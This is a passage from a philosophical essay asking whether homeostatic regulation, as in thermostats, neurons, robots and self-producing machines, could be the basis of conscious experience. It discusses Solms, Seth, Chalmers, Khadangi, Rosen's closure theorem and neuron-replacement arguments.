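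This excludes the car, but it isn't obvious why close contact should produce feeling. Engineers could build a sensor that strongly affects what it measures, though they would normally consider the effect a flaw.

### Solms and Friston on competing needs

The neuropsychologist Mark Solms and the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed in 2018 that feeling arises when a system has to rank its needs in circumstances it cannot fully predict. A thermostat never has to do this. An animal has several needs at once, and it cannot meet one by satisfying another, because no amount of water makes up for a lack of sleep. It also cannot rank them in a fixed order. A thirsty antelope should usually drink, but it should wait if there are lions at the waterhole. Thirst and fear feel different, so the antelope can tell which need is which, and the more urgent feeling guides what it does next.

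The theory relies on Friston's free-energy principle, according to which organisms act and learn so as to reduce a quantity that grows with their prediction errors. For a single error e, a simplified version is

F = ½ (ω e² − ln ω)

Here ω is the precision, or the system's confidence in a prediction. When ω is large, even a small error adds a lot to F. The second term prevents the system from keeping F low by having no confidence in anything. For errors of a typical size e, F is lowest when ω = 1/e². If the typical error doubles from 1 to 2, the best precision falls from 1 to 0.25, so the system should rely less on its usual way of meeting that need.

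Solms and Friston associate feeling with changes in a system's confidence in its predictions. Breathing may illustrate this. We normally breathe without noticing, but in a room full of smoke, the usual movements no longer bring the gases in the blood back to their normal levels. The error persists, and a desperate need for air takes over our attention.

A household thermostat has at most one need and one response to it, so it clearly fails their condition. But a more complex controller might have to keep a house warm, its air fresh and its walls dry. Opening the vents removes stale air but also lets out heat. Because the sensors are unreliable, the software uses a formula like the one above to weight their readings, and on a crowded evening it prioritizes fresh air over warmth. Few people would conclude that the controller feels the stuffiness, even though it ranks several targets under uncertainty.

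Solms could reply that fresh air is the household's need, not the controller's. This is reasonable, but it means that ranking needs is not enough and that the system must also depend on meeting them. Even then, the equation does not explain why adjusting ω should feel like anything.

### Seth on controlling a living body

Seth's theory also concerns prediction, but it gives more weight to life. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), which Seth co-authored, describes his view that a fundamental form of consciousness comes from the brain's predictions about the body's internal state. On his account, we experience these predictions as good or bad feelings that move us to act. The brain predicts blood pressure or temperature mainly to control it, and only secondarily to find out what it is.

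An integral controller already does something slightly like this. Its output settles higher in colder weather, so someone could work out the outdoor temperature from the output alone. An engineer could also give the battery-powered thermostat a weather forecast and a model of its own battery. On a cold evening, it would predict that the battery would fail and turn up the heating in advance. It would then predict and control a condition of its own operation, but it still seems very unlikely that it would dread the cold.

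Seth can answer the objection because he doesn't think prediction and control are enough for consciousness. Dror and colleagues describe him as a biological naturalist, meaning he holds that consciousness depends on the processes of living things. He questions whether the functions that matter for consciousness can be separated from the biology that carries them out. If they can't, the battery thermostat shares only the general form of what a brain does. He doesn't conclude that conscious artefacts are impossible, but he thinks they would have to be life-like in some relevant way. This excludes the thermostat but shifts the explanation from regulation to life, and a critic will want to know which feature of life is responsible.

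Regulation helps all three theories explain why so much of our experience is pleasant or unpleasant. Suffocation feels terrible because it threatens a variable the body has to control, and a theory that starts with colour vision has more trouble explaining this. It is harder to explain why there is any feeling at all, because the kidneys also respond to dehydration and, as far as anyone knows, don't feel thirst.

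### Chalmers on being a thermostat

Chalmers takes the opposite approach and asks why a thermostat should be excluded. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he imagined moving down a scale from people and fish to slugs, simple neural networks and thermostats, and asked where consciousness should "wink out". *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* gives his reasons for doubting that there is a good place to stop:

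1. Dogs and cats probably have experience, although they cannot report it, so experience doesn't require the ability to report.
2. It probably doesn't require the ability to think about one's own experience either. We seem to experience the edges of our visual field without thinking about them.
3. Complexity is not a criterion by itself. If experience needs complexity, this must be because complexity makes some particular function possible, and nobody has managed to say which.
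4. In a process such as colour vision, what seems most essential is that the system discriminates between things and uses the result to control its behaviour.
5. Mice and flies do this, and so does a thermostat.
6. So a thermostat might have some very simple experience.

In May 1997, the New York Review of Books printed part of Chalmers's description of this experience in an exchange between him and Searle. He gave the thermostat three states, which he compared to seeing all black, all white or all grey, and then said even this was far too rich. McCarthy had also given the thermostat three states, but his were beliefs. Chalmers denied that a thermostat thinks or wants anything, and attributed only experience to it. He considered the objection that a thermostat isn't alive, and wrote that "it is hard to see why that should make a principled difference".

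The fourth step is the weakest. Chalmers rejected some proposed criteria as too demanding and kept what was left, but the right criterion may be one that nobody has thought of. He was suitably cautious, calling the conclusion "just possible". Like Dennett's argument about adding parts to a thermostat, his argument shows at most that there is no sharp boundary. Experience could still fade out as systems get simpler, well before they are as simple as a thermostat.

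Regulation plays no part in Chalmers's argument, and this is the feature that matters most for a homeostatic criterion. The thermostat described earlier, with its sensor in one house and its radiator in another, distinguishes warm from cold and controls a radiator accordingly, so it meets his description. But it regulates nothing, because its heat never reaches the sensor. On his reasoning, it has as good a claim to experience as an ordinary thermostat. A defender of homeostasis who cites Chalmers in support would therefore be accepting that an ordinary thermostat has experience on grounds that make its feedback loop irrelevant.

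Chalmers also argued in his commentary on Lloyd that even if a simple network were conscious, a description of its processing would not explain why. He thought a more complicated model would explain more of the system's abilities but bring us no closer to explaining its experience. If he is right, the same applies to adding needs, predictions or slower loops to a thermostat.

### Replies to Chalmers

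Searle called panpsychism absurd in his review of Chalmers's book. Chalmers answered that he had explored the view and remained agnostic about it, and that Searle had given no argument against it. Searle then argued that the only systems we know to be conscious are people and some other animals with certain kinds of nervous system. They lose consciousness when a general anaesthetic or a blow to the head interferes with particular processes in the brain, and regain it when some of those processes resume. Searle said that a thermostat has nothing remotely like these processes.

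This is good evidence that brain processes cause our experience, but it doesn't show which of their features are responsible. Chalmers could still say that the essential feature is one that thermostats share. But if all we know is that some feature of brains is essential, a device with hardly any of the brain's features is a poor candidate for experience.

Searle also claimed that something is a thermostat only to someone who can interpret it or use it as one. That is true of the name and perhaps of the device's function. But if everyone left the house, the strip would still close the contact when the room cooled, and the room would still warm up. Searle's point may count against explaining experience by information, which was his main target, but regulation is a causal process that does not depend on anyone interpreting it.

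Wilson tries to provide the principled difference that Chalmers asked for. She says that if her behaviour were no more flexible than a thermostat's, it would be reasonable to conclude that she was unconscious. She admits that this answer is incomplete, since people with complete paralysis can be fully conscious while doing less than a thermostat does.

Her fuller answer is that consciousness is an adaptation found in animals that move about and protect themselves. Pain is useful to an animal that can get away from what is hurting it, but it would be useless to a coral, which is fixed to the sea floor. If experience evolved to solve such problems, we should not expect to find it in a thermostat, which has none of them.

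Wilson herself raises the difficulty that a property can be useful to animals without having evolved. Her example is weight, which stops animals from flying off the surface of the earth. Selection has adjusted how heavy the members of each species are, but everything with mass has weight. Chalmers could say the same about experience. Selection would then explain why pain makes us pull away from a fire, but not why there is any experience for selection to work on.

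In *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, Brette thinks that Searle's appeal to biology is circular, but he too doubts that thermostats are conscious. In a scene he takes from the television series *Bewitched*, a woman twitches her nose and everyone else freezes until she twitches it again. The frozen people experience nothing, because time has stopped for them. Brette infers that something in a fixed state, such as "hot" or "cold", can't experience anything either.

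The metal strip in a real thermostat keeps bending as the room warms. An engineer's diagram shows only two states, "on" and "off", and leaves out most of what happens in the device.

Brette's other argument is that the thermostat has no access to temperature. If its sensor were replaced with a random number generator, the rest of the device would work in the same way. Only an outside observer can connect its states with warmth and cold, so it cannot be conscious of temperature. After the replacement, however, the room would no longer return to 20°C. If regulation is what matters for experience, the candidate must include everything in the loop, which means the thermostat and the room together. Brette leaves open whether this combination might have experience, though most people will find that even less likely than experience in the thermostat alone.

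The same difficulty makes it unclear which system a homeostatic theory is about. Brette complains that integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system integrates information, doesn't define a conscious subject sensibly, since a part of a conscious system would count as another conscious system. He is criticizing that theory, not discussing thermostats, but his objection applies just as well to regulation. A block of flats can have control loops in each room, in each flat and in the boiler house, and a body can have them in its cells, in its organs and across the whole animal. Anyone who thinks regulation produces experience has to say how many subjects there are in the building or the body.

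### Regulation without experience

A single-cell criterion, on which a cell has experience because it regulates itself, implies that experience is implausibly common. The cultured neurons that recovered from baclofen regulated their average firing in a dish, and nearly every cell in the body regulates its volume, acidity and salt concentration. If such regulation were enough for experience, each of us would contain tens of trillions of subjects, most of them blood cells.

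Nobody can show that a red blood cell feels nothing. You are not aware of what your red blood cells do, but this proves only that their experiences, if they have any, are not part of yours. The argument against a single-cell criterion is that it implies an enormous number of subjects, with no independent evidence for any of them. Someone who restricts the criterion to neurons avoids most of these extra subjects, but then has to explain what is special about neurons, and it cannot be regulation because other cells regulate too.

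Changes in our own experience offer better evidence, because people can report on them. Patients usually report having had no experience under general anaesthetic, but during that time their kidneys go on adjusting the blood's salts and their pancreas goes on releasing insulin. (They may have had experiences and forgotten them, though this seems unlikely in every case.) The neurons in the rats' visual cortex also corrected high firing during sleep, though one might expect firing-rate homeostasis to stop then if it were responsible for experience.

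A defender of an organism-level criterion can reply that cultured neurons and blood cells are irrelevant, because experience belongs to the whole animal, and the animal is what survives or dies. A neuron in culture has been removed from the system that matters. This is a good answer, but it gives up the argument from neurons that began the thermostat comparison. If only the whole animal counts, the fact that its neurons return to a set point is no more significant than the fact that its liver cells do.

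The organism-level criterion also needs restricting, because plants are organisms. A rosebush keeps its water within limits by opening and closing pores in its leaves. According to Wilson, Richard Dawkins observed that even a rosebush reacts as a unit to changes inside and outside its boundary, and required a sentient organism to have a single nervous system and to move as a whole. Damasio, too, would deny that the rosebush feels anything, since it has no nervous system to map its condition. The anaesthetised patient does have one, but both theories can explain the patient's lack of experience as the result of the drug disrupting its function. But on these replies, the nervous system accounts for the difference between the cases, since regulation is present in all of them.

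### Experience without regulation

Regulation could still be necessary for experience, but the apparent evidence for this shows only that experience needs a working brain. If blood sugar falls far enough, people become confused and then lose consciousness, and a sudden drop in blood pressure makes them faint. Strangling also makes people lose consciousness. In each case, brain cells stop working because they run short of sugar or oxygen. To show that experience needs regulation, one would have to remove the regulation while keeping the brain properly supplied, and see whether experience failed anyway.

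Doctors do part of this whenever they take over one of the body's regulatory loops. In a glucose clamp, researchers infuse insulin at a steady rate, measure the volunteer's blood sugar every few minutes and adjust a sugar drip to hold it at a chosen value. The volunteer stays awake and can talk to the staff. Damage to the hypothalamus can leave a person unable to hold a steady body temperature, but the person remains conscious as long as somebody else keeps the room at a suitable temperature. In both cases the variable stays within bounds, but the body no longer does all the regulating.

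In REM sleep, when people most often report vivid dreams, mammals largely stop shivering and sweating in response to changes in temperature. These responses continue in deep sleep, when people report fewer dreams. The body's thermostat-like regulation of its temperature is therefore weaker during the stage with more experience.

None of this refutes the claim that experience needs some regulation, since each case removes only one loop and leaves hundreds running. A person with no regulation at all, whose every variable depended on outside machinery, would be a much better test, but medicine is nowhere near achieving this. The cases do suggest that no single bodily loop is essential to experience, and that it makes little difference whether a loop runs through the pancreas or a sugar drip.

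Damasio, Solms and Seth can accept this, because they are more interested in how the brain registers the body than in whether every bodily loop is working. The evidence is mixed. The insula is a region of cortex that receives a great deal of information about the body, but in 2013 Damasio and colleagues described a patient who had lost it on both sides and still had feelings such as pain and hunger. They concluded that the brainstem must be able to support feeling. Solms also thinks that feeling begins in the brainstem, partly because a small injury to its upper part can put someone in a coma.

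Loss of consciousness after brainstem injury is probably the best evidence that experience and regulation are connected, since the brainstem also helps to control breathing, heartbeat and blood pressure. But the cells that keep the cortex awake lie close to those that regulate the body, so an injury can destroy both even if experience doesn't depend on regulation. In patients in a vegetative state, the brainstem often maintains breathing, blood pressure and cycles of sleep and waking, yet the patients show no sign of awareness. Brain scans have revealed hidden awareness in some of them, so the absence of signs is not conclusive. So far, no evidence clearly shows that experience failed because regulation failed, rather than both failing because the brain was damaged or starved.

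### A framework that gives the thermostat zero

Chandaria and colleagues treat regulation as evidence of consciousness, neither necessary nor sufficient. Their framework, which they developed mainly to assess AI systems, has 37 indicators of consciousness on five levels. Nine concern behaviour, seven computation, seven physical causal structure, six self-maintenance and eight the interaction between a system and its environment. Theories of consciousness disagree about which level matters, so the framework calculates a probability for each and takes an average:

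P(C | E) = Σ P(L* = i) P(Cᵢ | E)

P(Cᵢ | E) is the probability, given the evidence E, that the system has the organisation that is sufficient for consciousness according to theories at level i. P(L* = i) is the probability that level i is the one that matters.

The thermostat is their negative test case. With what they call considerable charity, they grant it two of the 37 indicators, a response appropriate to the size of its cause and "a homeostatic regulation of some kind". Its calculated overall probability of consciousness is 0.000, and the weighting of the levels doesn't matter because each scores almost zero. A fly scores 0.913 when all levels count equally, based on a plausible set of indicators they made up for it. A healthy human scores 1.000.

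A simple calculation shows how much the result owes to the list of indicators. Suppose that each of the six self-maintenance indicators is present in 90% of systems with the relevant kind of consciousness and in 10% of other systems. An indicator that is present then multiplies the odds of consciousness by 9, and one that is absent divides them by 9. The thermostat has one and lacks five. If we start from even odds and ignore the other levels, the odds become

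9 / 9⁵ = 1/6,561

which is a probability of about 0.00015 and rounds to 0.000. If regulation had been the only indicator on the list, the probability would have been 0.9. The thermostat scores close to zero mainly because the list contains five other things that it lacks.

The calculation also assumes, as the framework does, that the indicators are independent once we know whether the system has the organisation in question. Their definitions make this doubtful. One of the six, interoceptive inference, is the ability to predict one's own internal condition. Another, embodied agency, requires actions driven by interoceptive states, so a system that lacks the first also lacks the second. If all five absences were really one missing feature counted five times, the thermostat's one success and one failure would cancel out and leave the odds even. The absences presumably overlap only in part.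 Chandaria and colleagues also say that they deliberately made their indicators more decisive than they were in the earlier model they came from, which pushes clear cases further towards 0 or 1.

Some of the indicators are close to circular. "Valenced affect", for example, requires "a felt quality of better or worse", so anyone who credited a thermostat with it would already have decided that the thermostat has experience.

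The two indicators they grant the thermostat are also open to argument. Read strictly, the homeostasis indicator requires a system to regulate its own internal parameters, but a wall thermostat regulates the temperature of a room. They do not grant it sensorimotor coupling, in which a system's actions change what it senses, which in turn guides its actions, though a thermostat seems to fit that description exactly. Adding this indicator would hardly have changed the result, because the thermostat would still lack most of the others at the same level.

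Chandaria and colleagues describe the human and the thermostat as checks of face validity, cases where the answer seems obvious and the model should give a sensible one. This is a reasonable way to test a model, but the thermostat's score of 0.000 can't support the claim that thermostats lack experience, because the researchers used that claim to judge whether the model was working. Chalmers would ask why the list has seven computational indicators rather than just the two abilities he thought essential, discriminating and controlling behaviour, both of which a thermostat has.

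### Khadangi's causal liability

Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, gives a reason for excluding the thermostat that does not depend on counting indicators. His causal liability theory asks what makes a process the kind of thing to which experiences could belong. His answer is that the process must inherit the consequences of its own decisions. He calls these decisions "discriminations", and they need not be conscious. The theory has four conditions:

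1. Each state of the process arises from earlier ones through an unbroken chain of causes.
2. The process itself settles which of several alternatives happens, even if something outside triggers the choice.
3. What it settles now changes the conditions under which it settles something later.
4. The consequences stay within that same history, and a copy cannot inherit them in its place.

Khadangi claims that processes that meet all four conditions are candidates for having experience. He also makes a bolder conjecture, that meeting the conditions is necessary and sufficient for a minimal form of experience. He ran experiments on language models to show that researchers can test for the conditions, but he says the experiments bear only on the first claim.

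A thermostat changes the temperature that it will later detect, so its actions affect its future. Khadangi considers this too weak a criterion, since a falling stone also changes where it can land. He argues that a conventional thermostat fails because its switching need not alter the organisation that produces its later switching. An equivalent unit could replace it and continue controlling the room without any loss of accumulated history.

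This is less secure than it looks, because between its two switching temperatures an on-off thermostat's next action depends on its previous one. If someone replaced it halfway through a warming period with a unit that started in the "off" position, the room would cool to the lower switching temperature before the heating resumed. The effect is small and soon disappears, but Khadangi expressly allows temporary changes, including working memory, to meet the third condition.

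The integral heater is a clearer problem, because its output depends on all the errors it has accumulated. If someone replaces its controller during a cold week with one that has no history, the room will cool while the new controller catches up. Copying the old controller's output into the new one would avoid this, but Khadangi insists that copying a state does not transfer the history that produced it. If that reasoning makes an animal's past its own, it does the same for the heater. He would have to require changes to the machinery itself, not just to a stored number, or else accept that an ordinary improvement in heating control produces a small amount of experience.

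Dror and colleagues avoid this result by treating history as insufficient. They hold that subjectivity needs hysteresis, meaning an internal trace of the past that influences present responses. The gap between a thermostat's two switching temperatures is a standard engineering example of hysteresis in a broader sense. But they add that a system may store its history without having a point of view, and that subjectivity also requires the system to be an individual that maintains itself and its boundary with the world. They say that even meeting both conditions would not settle whether the system was conscious.

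Khadangi is more willing to accept surprising cases. He says that bacteria and controllers that keep learning may meet his conditions, and that if they do, they have minimal experience under his conjecture. He refuses to add a complexity threshold just to exclude them. He acknowledges that someone could imagine a "liability zombie" that meets every condition but feels nothing. His conjecture implies that no such thing exists, but he does not claim to have proved it.

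He also has a rule for counting subjects. If all causal influence between two parts of an organism were cut, with each part's own workings left as intact as possible, and both parts still met the four conditions, they would be separate candidates, and the bolder claim makes each of them a subject. The serotonin neurons that Navarro and colleagues studied fire steadily without stimulation, and each one's recent firing affects how readily it fires next. They look like separate candidates by this test, so a human brain may contain a great many subjects in addition to the person.

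Khadangi calls this a risky prediction, because strong evidence that such a brain had only one subject would count against his theory. But that evidence seems hard to get, because a person can report only their own experience and would say the same things whether or not their neurons had experiences of their own.

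## Whether a silicon system could meet the conditions

Electronic hardware can regulate, as digital thermostats and chemical plant controllers already do. It can also nest its control loops and compute its own targets. It is harder to say whether such hardware could make its own set points or depend for its existence on what it regulates, partly because people who argue about silicon systems often have different machines in mind.

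A *program* on a general-purpose computer is a set of instructions that could run just as well on another machine if the first one broke. A *robot* with an electronic controller has a particular body, with a battery and motors, but people made all of it. A *self-producing machine*, which nobody has yet built, would make and repair its own parts, including the electronics that control it.

Arguments about silicon systems go wrong when they apply a point about one kind of machine to another. "A simulated storm leaves the computer dry" is a good point about a program, but it doesn't apply to a robot, which can break in a fall. Nor does the fact that a robot can run out of energy make a chess program on a laptop any more vulnerable.

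### Machines that look for energy

Villalobos and Dewhurst argue that a computer could be precarious. Their example is a physical version of the Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer of 1936, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Engineers normally give a computer a power supply that doesn't depend on whether its answers are right, but they choose this arrangement because it suits the users. One could instead imagine a mobile Turing machine that runs on chemical energy and computes where to find more of it. Its computations would then enable the energy supply they depend on.

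Villalobos and Dewhurst conclude that this machine would have some degree of precariousness, "or something close to that". They admit that imagining it doesn't prove that a computer could be precarious in the full sense enactivists intend. Enactivists connect precariousness with norms, purposes and being an individual, none of which Villalobos and Dewhurst address. They also set experience aside, noting that enactivists may have other reasons to deny that cognition is computation.

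In a blog post about the paper, Dewhurst goes further, claiming that a computer that found its own energy and maintained its own physical structure would be precarious in just the same sense as living things. These two abilities are very different, since a robot can find energy but would have to be a self-producing machine to maintain its whole structure.

Dewhurst ends with a film of the robots that W. Grey Walter built around 1950. These "tortoises" used valves rather than silicon chips, but they came close to the imagined machine because they could return to a lighted hutch to recharge. A tortoise that failed to reach the hutch stopped, with its motors and valves intact.

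If its owner then plugged it into the wall, its activity would stop being precarious, as the battery thermostat's does in summer. A hospital patient on a drip is different, because the drip supplies water, sugar and salts but the patient's cells still have to rebuild their own membranes and enzymes.

### Robots that regulate simulated neurons

In 2000 Di Paolo described simulated robots with something very like firing-rate homeostasis. Each robot had two light sensors, two motors and a small network of artificial neurons. An evolutionary procedure selected robots that approached lights and kept their neurons' firing within a middle range. Whenever a neuron's firing left that range, a rule changed the strengths of its connections until the firing returned.

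Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, so robots that had steered towards lights now steered away. The unfamiliar input pushed neurons out of range, and their connections began to change. Given enough time, some robots approached lights again, although selection had never included swapped sensors. Ashby's Homeostat also changed its connections until it became stable, but in Di Paolo's robots the regulated variable was the activity of the controller's own neurons.

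Di Paolo's robots combined middling firing rates with approaching lights because the procedure had rewarded both, not because one requires the other. If he had rewarded robots for avoiding lights, the same regulation would presumably have helped to restore avoidance. He also supplied the permitted range of firing rates, the rule for changing connections and the simulated body. A robot whose neurons stayed out of range would still have existed.

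Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) point out in *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour* that a model can explain a phenomenon without being an instance of it. They discuss one model of an agent that gives itself instructions and another that uses homeostatic changes in connections to study how preferences form. In their view, neither comes close to being autonomous. As long as a designer determines what a robot is and the robot can't reconstitute itself, its goals belong to the designer.

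But they don't think artificial autonomy is impossible. A designer could provide suitable materials and conditions and let a self-sustaining system form. It might not even need a metabolism, because they think patterns of behaviour could also sustain themselves. A habit is a plausible example. Someone's daily run keeps her fit enough to enjoy running, which makes the next run likely, and the habit fades if she stops. A robot might acquire a habit that depended on practice in the same way, even though its hardware did not. But if the habit consisted of numbers in memory, the robot's owner could restore it from a backup, and nobody can restore the runner's habit that way.

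### Vulnerable bodies and borrowed parts

In a 2019 paper, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building machines that have self-preservation as a goal of their own. The machines would be made from soft materials with sensors throughout, so they could detect pressure or a tear in their skin, relate this to what they saw and heard, and act to protect themselves. Man and Damasio suggested that such machines might then have equivalents of feeling, which would help them evaluate their own behaviour.

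They proposed such a robot but did not report building one. The proposal follows naturally from Damasio's view that feeling requires a nervous system that registers the body's condition. A soft body would give the robot much more to register than a battery gauge does. But vulnerability alone adds little, since the thermostat with a battery that cracks in the cold was vulnerable too. The proposal also needs the claim that regulating a vulnerable body gives rise to a stake in its condition, which the thermostat objection disputes.

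*Robot metabolism*, a 2025 paper by Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues, describes robots the team built from bars that could lengthen and shorten and had magnetic connectors at their ends. Separate bars crawled together and joined into flat shapes, which could fold up into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with triangular faces. One tetrahedron picked up another bar and used it like a walking stick, which increased its speed downhill by about two thirds. The robots could also shed a broken bar and replace it with one from their surroundings or from another robot.

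These are genuine examples of growth and repair, but people manufactured every bar, including its motors, battery and electronics, and worked out how the modules should move. The robots attached finished bars and could not make new ones, whereas a cell breaks down food and builds enzymes from the pieces.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, would exclude the robots for this reason. They require a self-producing system to make its components from raw matter, so a machine that repairs itself using prefabricated parts and a control loop that someone else designed doesn't qualify. They say they know of no artificial system that qualifies.

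### What a simulation leaves out

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) classify 14 objections to digital consciousness. Only some are arguments that it is impossible, while others are arguments that it would be very difficult to achieve. Some are arguments only against the view that computation is what produces consciousness, and leave open whether a digital machine could be conscious for another reason.

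The argument from simulation is most convincing against programs, because running an equation that describes a precarious thing doesn't create one. Someone can put the equation for the model cell, which made its own machinery and dwindled to nothing when it had too little, in a spreadsheet. With the machinery set to 0.4 and the food supply to 2.5, the cell "dies", but the laptop is unharmed and typing 0.4 again brings the cell back. The user could also pause the calculation for a thousand years without losing anything, whereas an active cell that stopped its repairs would soon fall apart.

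Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, extend the argument to robots. Drawing on recent work by Alexander Lerchner, they point out that a robot's sensors turn light and heat into voltages, which a converter turns into digital states. The program works only on those states, so adding a camera and wheels gives it no more direct contact with the world. They call such machines "tin-can" robots because an engineer made the parts and connected them from outside.

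They also argue that what a circuit computes depends on how an observer interprets it. For example, a logic gate might output 5 volts when both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. This gate computes AND if 5 volts stands for "true", but OR if 0 volts does.

This is a good reason not to base a mind on the labels we give to voltages, but regulation doesn't depend on those labels. If the gate is connected to a heater that runs at 5 volts, the heater will warm the room under the same conditions whatever an engineer calls the gate. The energy-seeking robot's program may handle only digital states, but the robot as a whole includes a battery that really runs down. Likewise, an animal's brain cells have no direct contact with sunlight, but nobody concludes that the animal has no contact with the world.

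Bishop and Nasuto consider a reply of this kind from Ryota Kanai, who distinguishes a system's own causal organisation from the meanings observers assign to it. They answer that a thermostat and a neuron have much of their causal organisation in common, and that this shared organisation makes neither of them conscious. This uses the thermostat objection to defend the view that metabolism makes the difference. Because a robot's battery is real, the dispute shifts from simulation to what a system has to be made of.

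### Whether self-production needs living matter

In a 2012 paper on autopoiesis, Bich and Argyris Arnellos resisted treating it as an abstract pattern that could be built from any material. The parts of a self-producing network have to make one another, so they need suitable physical and chemical properties. Protein chains in water fold into enzymes and fatty molecules gather into membranes without anyone putting them together, while steel gears in a box don't assemble themselves.

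Silicon's chemistry is unpromising. Campero and colleagues mention that a silicon copy of a human would breathe out silicon dioxide, which is sand. Carbon dioxide is a gas, which is much easier to get rid of. They suggest that defenders of biology may mean only that carbon is the better building material, not that it has some special inner nature.

Having the right materials is not enough either. Bishop and Nasuto describe a robot controlled by a culture of living rat neurons on a grid of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and their activity steered it, but the researchers saw no sign of understanding or independent agency. Bishop and Nasuto infer that a mind requires the metabolic organisation of a whole organism. The experiment is weaker evidence than they suggest, since nobody knows what agency in a small culture would look like. But it does show that living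 cells can serve as components in a machine that does nothing to produce them.

None of this rules out a self-producing machine. Its parts must be able to make one another, and some material other than proteins and fats might allow that. The machine might not have to work like a cell. A factory that mined its own ore, made its own chips and rebuilt its own machine tools would produce its own parts without any of them being alive.

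Bekkers and Ciaunica also say that their criterion doesn't depend on the material, and that a conscious AI would have to be a new form of life. But elsewhere they say that a truly self-producing system not based on carbon would count as evidence against their framework. These claims conflict, because if self-production is what matters, such a system would show only that self-production doesn't require carbon.

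### What Rosen's theorem establishes

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that no machine could be alive. His argument uses Aristotle's idea of an efficient cause, which is whatever brings a change about. When an enzyme turns sugar into something else, the sugar is the material and the enzyme is the efficient cause. A system is closed to efficient causation if it makes all of its own efficient causes, even if its raw materials come from outside. Rosen called a system a mechanism if a computer could run every model of it, and argued that no system closed to efficient causation is a mechanism.

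His student Aloisius Louie later developed the mathematics. Bishop and Nasuto call the result "not a philosophical conjecture but a proven mathematical result". They add that closure is all or nothing, so adding parts to a machine will never gradually turn it into a living thing.

A small example shows what kind of closure the mathematics describes. Count round a circle of five numbers, 0 to 4, so that 4 + 1 is 0. Let three kinds of function work as follows:

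fₖ takes a number and adds k to it.
Φₘ takes a number x and produces the function f whose subscript is x + m.
βₓ takes the function fₖ and produces the function Φ whose subscript is k − x.

Suppose the food is the number 1 and the metabolism is f₂, which turns 1 into 3. The repair function, Φ₄, takes the product 3 and produces f₂, because 3 + 4 is 2 on this circle. The repair function also needs replacing, and Rosen proposed that the metabolic product could do this itself. Acting as β₃, the product turns f₂ into Φ₄, because 2 − 3 is 4 on the circle. The system now produces every function it uses, so only the food comes from outside.

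Anyone can calculate this with a pencil, so a computer can compute closure of this algebraic kind. Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart made the point more generally in 2009 by expressing closure to efficient causation in a standard formal language for computable functions. Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho had argued in 2006 that Rosen's central proof fails, but Louie rejected their criticism.

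A defender can object that these examples miss Rosen's claim, because he allowed that a computer could run some models of an organism and denied only that it could run all of them. But that makes the theorem compatible with successful simulations, and its defenders still have to explain why the model that no computer can run should matter for having goals or feelings. A defender can also object that I supplied the rules for counting round the circle in the arithmetic example, whereas a cell's enzymes physically make one another. That is fair, but it is the difference between a simulation and the real thing, which we can draw without the theorem.

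Bishop and Nasuto also compare an organism to a curved surface. A flat map can describe each small region of a globe very well, even though the globe isn't flat. Similarly, they argue, biologists can describe each part of an organism as a mechanism although the whole isn't one. The comparison shows that a whole can lack a property that all its parts have. But a computer can represent a globe as a set of flat maps with rules for joining their edges, so the comparison gives no reason to think that the whole organism is beyond computation.

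Even if Rosen's theorem is sound, it doesn't rule out a self-producing machine. In the theorem, "mechanism" means a system whose every model a computer could run, not a thing that engineers built from metal and silicon. If a factory made every tool it needed, it would be closed to efficient causation, and by Rosen's reasoning it would not be a mechanism. Bishop and Nasuto themselves allow that a non-biological system might be conscious if it had the right physical organisation.

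The claim that closure is all or nothing is hard to apply even to people. Several of our enzymes need thiamine (vitamin B1) as a working part, and our bodies can't make it. One could count thiamine as a raw material, since the body modifies it before use. But builders of the RepRap, a 3D printer that prints many of its own plastic parts, also have to buy its motors and electronics, which they call "vitamins". A rule that counts people as closed but not the printer would have to consider how much of the work each system does for itself, which is a matter of degree.

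### Replacing a neuron's regulator

Suppose a surgeon disables the calcium-dependent chemistry that adjusts a neuron's receptors and replaces it with a tiny chip. The chip measures calcium and signals the cell to add or remove receptors, following the same law the chemistry did. If the neuron's input falls by half, its firing recovers towards 4 Hz over the next few days, and every other neuron receives the same signals it would have received with the original chemistry.

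Functionalists hold that mental states depend on what a system's parts do and not on their material, so they would say that nothing mental has changed. Chalmers extended this to the whole brain with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job.
2. Because the chips do the same job, the person goes on saying and doing the same things.
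3. If her experience were fading, she would keep sincerely judging it to be vivid, with no fault in her reasoning.
4. It is implausible that a rational person could be so badly wrong about her own experience.
5. So her experience probably stays the same.

Whether a silicon replacement does "the same job" depends on what the job includes. Navarro and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they blocked neurons' sodium channels and used a computer to inject the missing current through an electrode. The electrode supplied the charge but not the sodium that normally carries it. In the frog neurons that Pellizzari and colleagues studied, a build-up of sodium speeds up a pump that restrains firing for up to a minute. If an electrode replaced the sodium channels in those cells, the pulses could look the same at first, but less sodium would enter and the pump would restrain firing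 less.

An engineer could have the computer estimate the missing sodium and reduce the current accordingly. But the pump also uses ATP, and the amount of ATP affects other processes in the cell. Each correction gives the replacement something else to detect or change.

The philosopher Rosa Cao makes a general objection of this kind. As Campero and colleagues summarise it, a replacement neuron would have to respond to many chemicals, in ways that varied across its surface and depended on its past. It would also have to keep changing its connections and its release of neurotransmitter. Cao thinks the difficulty is not just a limit of present technology, because the laws of nature limit which materials can do all these things at once.

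Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, raised related doubts in 2016. Metabolism takes place among molecules in water, and cells make use of the constant motion that heat gives those molecules. Brains also have electrical rhythms that spread across many cells, in addition to the signals that pass along particular connections. If these activities are part of what a neuron contributes to the mind, a chip that reproduces only the neuron's firing is not enough, and a device that reproduced them all might have to be very like a neuron. Campero and colleagues call this view fine-grained functionalism. They class it as a practical challenge, meaning that it would make digital consciousness unlikely but not impossible.

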